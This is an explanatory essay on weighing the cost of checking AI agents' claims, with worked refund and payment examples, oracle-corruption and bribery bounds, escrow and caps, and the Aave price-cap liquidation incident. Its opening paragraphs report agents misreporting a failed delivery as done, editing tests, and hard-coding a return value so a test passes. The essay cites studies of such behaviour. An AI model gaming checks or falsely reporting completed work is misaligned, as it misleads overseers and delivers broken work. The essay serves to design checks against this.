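*EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route. In two runs, the model tried to deliver them without permission and the tool refused. It admitted the failure in one run but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both runs, the model later got permission, completed the delivery and earned the full reward, because the scoring program checked only the final state. To reward honest reporting, the program also has to compare each report with the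 log up to that point.

For software, the outcome check is usually a set of tests, and the agent can often make them pass without writing correct code. Suppose an agent is writing a function that calculates refunds, and one test expects $120 for order 81. The agent could edit the test, or it could leave the tests unchanged and add a line that returns 120 whenever the order number is 81.

An agent can stage a passing result by adding one line of code written to pass that particular test. The log then correctly records that the test passed, and anyone who reruns it will get the same result. Rerunning a test exposes a false report, but it doesn't reveal the special case. If the tests also determine a training reward, a model that writes the special case receives the same reward as one that solves the problem.

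ImpossibleBench, which *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites, measures test exploitation by giving agents tests that contradict the written specification. An agent can pass these tests only by departing from the specification, so every pass can be mechanically identified as an exploit.

A designer can prevent the agent from editing the tests by keeping them where it can't write. To catch special cases, the designer should test the code on inputs the agent hasn't seen, such as 50 past orders chosen at random after the agent has finished. The agent shouldn't get the results of these hidden tests and then try again, because over many attempts it could work out what the tests contain. A reviewer who reads the code may also notice a line that mentions order 81.

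Genuine tests can also cover less than an agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported everything complete. But when a table's keys already had a certain form, the code stopped before it reached the indexes, and neither test caught this.

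## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

A careful reviewer would probably have noticed the missing indexes, but reviewers cost money and take time. Most claims are true, so most checks don't change what the agent does. A designer has to work out which checks prevent more harm than they cause.

Suppose an agent acts on a claim unless a check stops it. Running the check is worthwhile if

*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*rB*

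where

- *p* is the chance that the claim is false
- *m* is the share of false claims that the check misses
- *L* is the loss from acting on a false claim
- *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay
- *r* is the share of true claims that the check wrongly refuses
- *B* is the value of acting on a true claim.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the resources the check uses plus the value lost by turning away honest claimants.

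The table applies the rule to two payments, using assumed figures. In both, 2% of claims are false. The check misses 1.4% of the false claims, as PCM did in Ghosh's benchmark, and wrongly refuses 1% of the true ones. Paying an honest customer's $120 refund is worth $20 to the retailer in future business, and paying a genuine $50,000 invoice on time is worth $1,000.

| | $120 refund | $50,000 transfer |
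|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, *p*(1 − *m*)*L* | $2.37 | $986.00 |
| Cost of wrongful refusals, (1 − *p*)*rB* | $0.20 | $9.80 |
| Most that a check can cost and still pay | $2.17 | $976.20 |
| Automatic check costing one cent | Pays | Pays |
| Human review costing $4 | Doesn't pay | Pays |

The $4 review would lose money on the refund even if the reviewer never made a mistake, because the average loss it could prevent is only $2.40. It saves money when more than about 3.5% of claims are false, or when the refund is above about $213. The retailer should therefore have a program check every refund and send a person only the large or doubtful ones. If one in five doubtful claims is false, reviewing one prevents an average loss of about $23.70 and costs about $4.20.

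A check's error rates can matter more than its price. In *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), nine AI models decided whether to release payment for finished work. When the only evidence was the worker's own report, four models never approved defective work but approved only 41.7% to 50% of legitimate work. At a 50% refusal rate, wrongful refusals would cost the retailer $9.80 per refund, so such a check would lose money even if it were free. The models that approved more than 70% of legitimate work also approved 43.3% to 96.7% of defective work.

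The cases were synthetic, and the researchers' company is developing a competing method. But the explanation seems sound. Reports on good and bad work read alike, so a model could be lenient or strict but couldn't tell good work from bad.

A second check is worth less than the first. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that requiring an action to pass a model's check as well as a program's can't let more false claims through, but can increase wrongful refusals. Once the $50,000 transfer has passed the automatic check, the chance that the claim is false drops from 2% to about 0.03%. A $4 review with the same error rates would then prevent an average loss of $14.22 but cost $14.00 in total, mostly from wrongful refusals. Even that 22-cent gain depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the program's, which is unlikely if both read the same records.

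### When refusing is better than checking

The rule compares checking with acting unchecked, but the agent can also decline to act. With the figures above, paying the $50,000 invoice unchecked would lose $20 on average, so an agent that doesn't check should decline to pay. Compared with declining, the check is worth about $956 minus its cost, and the agent should still run it.

A check is worth nothing if its result can't change what the agent should do. Suppose a supplier offers $10 off if the company sends a $50,000 payment to a new bank account today, before the bank can confirm who owns it. Even if the automatic check passes, the remaining risk amounts to an average loss of $14.43, which is more than the discount. The agent should wait for the bank's confirmation whether or not the check passes, so it has no reason to pay for the check.

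In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this principle, which they credit to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. They study agents that act on notes from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address. A 60-day-old address may be good enough for posting routine documents but not for shipping something valuable. They prove that, with an imperfect check, the best choice moves from acting to checking to refusing as the possible loss grows. If the check takes too many resources, the best choice moves directly from acting to refusing.

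Their program, AMV-Guard, chooses checks this way. When the researchers kept the notes the same and changed only the possible loss, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In one simulated environment, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. In another, it spent 21.3% less, but it let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). The method saves money fairly reliably, but its safety depends on how well it estimates the risks in a new setting.

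Delay can be the largest part of *c*. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) isolates it in a puzzle where one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the prize by a factor γ, which is less than 1. The agent should choose a box once its confidence exceeds γ. If each look shrinks the prize by 5%, γ is 0.95, so an agent that is 96% sure should choose. A wrong choice in the puzzle only forfeits the prize, so an agent whose mistake could lose $50,000 needs to be much surer than that.

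### When people respond to the check

The rule treats *p* as fixed, which is reasonable for accidents but not for fraud. Suppose the retailer finds that only 2% of refund claims are false and stops checking refunds under $150. It measured that 2% while the checks were discouraging false claims. Once people learn that these refunds aren't checked, more of them will make false claims. The retailer loses money on the average unchecked $120 refund when more than one claim in seven is false.

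Checking large payments more strictly than small ones creates a similar opening, because a thief could split one large claim into many small ones. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan simulated payments between $1 and $100,000. A uniformly strict rule let none through, while a rule whose strictness scaled with the amount let 40.7% through and still required strong evidence for 99.9% of the money. The simulation didn't test claim splitting, since its payments didn't change in response to the rule.

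Random checks mean that any false claim might be caught, but they deter only people who have something to lose. If the retailer checks one refund in five, a false claim still pays on average unless the customer loses more than four times the refund when caught. Closing an account might deter a regular customer, but not someone who opens a new account for each claim.

*p* can also change without the designer noticing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that detecting such a change is valuable only if it would alter how much the agent checks. The one-cent check saves more than it costs whenever more than about 0.2% of refund claims are false, so the retailer can run it without tracking *p* closely, but it needs to track *p* to decide when to start the $4 reviews.

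### Making corruption cost more than it can release

Oracle designers often avoid estimating *p* and instead ask what it would cost to corrupt the evidence. The evidence is safe to rely on if

*C* > *G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *Gₙ*

where *C* is the cost of corrupting it and each *G* is what an attacker could gain from one of the *n* actions that depend on it. UMA builds its voting system on this condition, on the view that anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle for a price.

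Many small payments can together violate the condition even when each one looks safe. Suppose an employee would enter false refund approvals for a $5,000 bribe. Nobody would pay that to steal one $120 refund, but 42 refunds would cover the bribe. If the retailer checks refunds against its other records only once a week, 100 false approvals a day would release $84,000 before anyone noticed.

The total is also hard to know, because other people may start relying on the same evidence. UMA lists "parasitic usage" as an area of research, since its design requires knowing at all times what an attacker could gain across every contract that relies on the oracle. Similarly, the retailer's warranty team might start shipping replacements based on refund approvals without telling whoever designed the refund check.

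According to OpenZeppelin (2020), UMA planned to raise the cost of corrupting its oracle by using fees to buy its own tokens whenever corruption was worth more than the price of a majority of the votes.

If paid evaluators approve the work, their deposits can provide the protection. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, point out that a briber can buy an evaluator who has no deposit for no more than that evaluator's future work is worth, however much money the approval releases. To deter bribery, each deposit has to exceed

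*g*/(*tq*)

where *g* is the attacker's gain, *t* is the number of approvals required and *q* is the chance that an evaluator who approves bad work loses the deposit. For a $50,000 payment that needs three approvals, with a 50% chance of a penalty, each evaluator has to deposit more than $33,333. A larger deposit doesn't help against an attacker who misleads honest evaluators instead of paying them.

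The chance of getting caught strongly affects whether collusion pays. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers a secret protected by five cloud providers, any three of which could expose it together. It assumes that three colluding providers have a 4.4% chance of getting caught and that each would then lose business worth about $7.5 billion. Although the three would be risking $22.5 billion in total, collusion pays if the secret is worth more than about $1 billion. The paper describes its assumptions as somewhat ad hoc.

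### What the main checks cost

The table collects the costs of the main checks. The figures come from different tests and years, so they are only a rough guide.

| Check | Money | Delay | Messages or data | Deposit | Who sees what | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record directly | Almost none | Very little | One request | None | The agent sees the record | The record keeper |
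| PCM message | Very little after setup | Up to about 1 s | 4–6 KB | None | The receiver sees the cited records | The signer |
| Web proof | Running a verifier | 1–2 s in proxy mode, 4–16 s in MPC mode | About 30 MB of uploads in MPC mode | None | The verifier sees only what the claimant reveals | The website and the verifier or notary |
| Average price over 25 blocks | About $60 if calculated on the blockchain | About 17 minutes | Prices from each block | None | Prices are already public | Block producers |
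| Agreement despite *f* faulty agents | Running at least 3*f* + 1 agents | Several rounds | At least *f*²/32 messages | None | Every agent sees the proposal | At least 2*f* + 1 of the agents |
| Optimistic oracle | A reward for the proposer | Two hours, or days after a dispute | A few transactions | $750 from each side | The public sees the question | Token holders |
| Gate on an agent's tools | About 1.3 cents a task | Some longer conversations | One state reading per action | None | The gate sees the records it needs | The rule's author and the record keepers |
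| Manager's review | $4 in the example | Minutes to days | One case file | None | The manager sees the file | The manager |

Factors other than money often decide whether a check is worthwhile. A retailer can't publish customers' complaints, so it would probably reject an optimistic oracle for refunds before considering the $750 deposit. A designer should also compare whom the company would have to trust under each method.

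### How a price limit caused $26 million of liquidations

People can easily underestimate the harm from wrongful refusals, because a safeguard can work for years before it fails. On 10 March 2026, a limit designed to stop price manipulation caused the lending service Aave to liquidate borrowers who had done nothing wrong.

Aave accepts a token called wstETH as collateral. The token slowly gains value against a related token, stETH, as it earns interest. A system called CAPO caps this exchange rate to stop anyone from inflating it and borrowing against the inflated value. The cap is a stored rate from an earlier date plus the most growth Aave allows for the time since then.

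Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by the risk manager that ran the system, explains what went wrong:

1. The stored rate was about 1.1572. Chaos Labs' software tried to replace it with the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282.
2. A second safeguard allows the stored rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919.
3. The software still dated this rate seven days back, so CAPO added only a week's growth and set the cap at about 1.1939.
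4. The true rate was about 1.229, so Aave valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

Some borrowers were close enough to their limits for this to trigger liquidation. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth $26 million, from 34 accounts. The borrowers lost much less than that, because the liquidations also repaid their debts. The liquidators gained about 499 ETH, roughly $1 million. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH of this, and Chaos Labs recommended that Aave's treasury cover the rest of the borrowers' losses.

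Chaos Labs blamed the configuration rather than the design. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a response from another firm that monitors Aave's risks, notes that this was the first update from a newly deployed automated agent. The 3% limit was already known, so a simulation would have revealed the error before the update went out. In its reply, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but wrote that CAPO had run for about two years without a false positive, and that the problem arose only because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year.

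LlamaRisk seems right about the testing. Each safeguard followed its own rule, and the error came from combining them, so testing either one alone would not have revealed it. Chaos Labs is now adding a check that the cap can't fall below the current rate plus some room for growth.

A designer who estimated *r* from CAPO's first two years would have put it at zero and missed the possibility that one bad setting could reject the true price for every borrower at once. *B* also has to include harm to customers, since Aave had no bad debt. LlamaRisk recommends asking in advance what would happen if an automated agent made the most extreme change its limits allow. The retailer could likewise test what happens if, for example, its refund gate misreads every order date.

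### Caps, delays, escrow and reversible actions

A designer can often reduce the loss from a false claim more cheaply than the number of false claims that get through.

| Substitute | How it limits the loss | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits how much the agent can pay out | Honest claims above the cap have to wait | An attacker can use up the cap and block everyone else |
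| Delay | Gives someone time to stop the payment | Honest claimants wait too | It does nothing if nobody investigates |
| Escrow | Holds the money until someone approves its release | The money is unavailable in the meantime | The approver can be wrong or corrupt |
| Reversible action | Lets the company undo a mistake | The company has to notice and act in time | A thief may move the money first |

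A cap can restore the cost-of-corruption condition. If the retailer compares its records every night and limits total refunds to $4,000 a day, paying a $5,000 bribe is no longer profitable. The limit allows only 33 refunds of $120 a day, so a faulty batch of kettles could leave honest customers waiting. Caps are also useful in an emergency. During the wstETH incident, Aave lowered its caps on borrowing the token from 180,000 and 70,000 to 1 in each of the two affected markets.

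Delaying a large payment can cost very little. At 10% annual interest, holding $50,000 for a day costs about $14, and the company can use the time to call the supplier on a number it already has. Delaying a repair is more dangerous. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) warn in *Vault as a credit instrument* that operators of lending services can't intervene in a crisis if every change to the settings has to wait. A designer can let staff tighten a limit or stop payments immediately, and require a delay only for loosening a limit. Immediate changes still need testing, because a limit can end up too tight, as Aave's price cap did.

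Escrow works well when the parties can agree on what to hold back. In an example from *RAILS*, a company hires a coding agent for $1,500 and requires it to deposit $500. The agent fixes the bug but adds outside software without permission. The company releases $1,300, keeps $200 to cover removing the software, and holds the deposit until a 24-hour appeal period ends.

But an escrow contract doesn't check the quality of the work. Sun and colleagues passed AI evaluators' verdicts on 120 requests through an escrow contract, and all 3,840 settlements followed the verdicts correctly. When the researchers also accepted verdicts in looser formats, the contract released 67 more payments, 40 of them for answers that human raters had placed below the required standard.

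If an action is easy to reverse, even a cheap check may barely be worth running. If the retailer can recover 90% of a mistaken $120 refund, *L* falls to $12. The check then prevents an average loss of about 24 cents and costs about 21 cents, one cent to run it and the rest from wrongful refusals. But the retailer shouldn't base *L* on how often it recovers money from honest customers, because a thief will try to spend or move the money before anyone notices.

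The retailer can make the refund on order 81 easier to reverse by giving the customer $120 in store credit immediately, then converting any unspent credit to cash once the warehouse receives the broken kettle. An honest customer can order a replacement the same day. If a dishonest customer spends the credit before the retailer cancels it, the retailer loses goods that cost it less than $120, and the customer has to give a delivery address to receive them.
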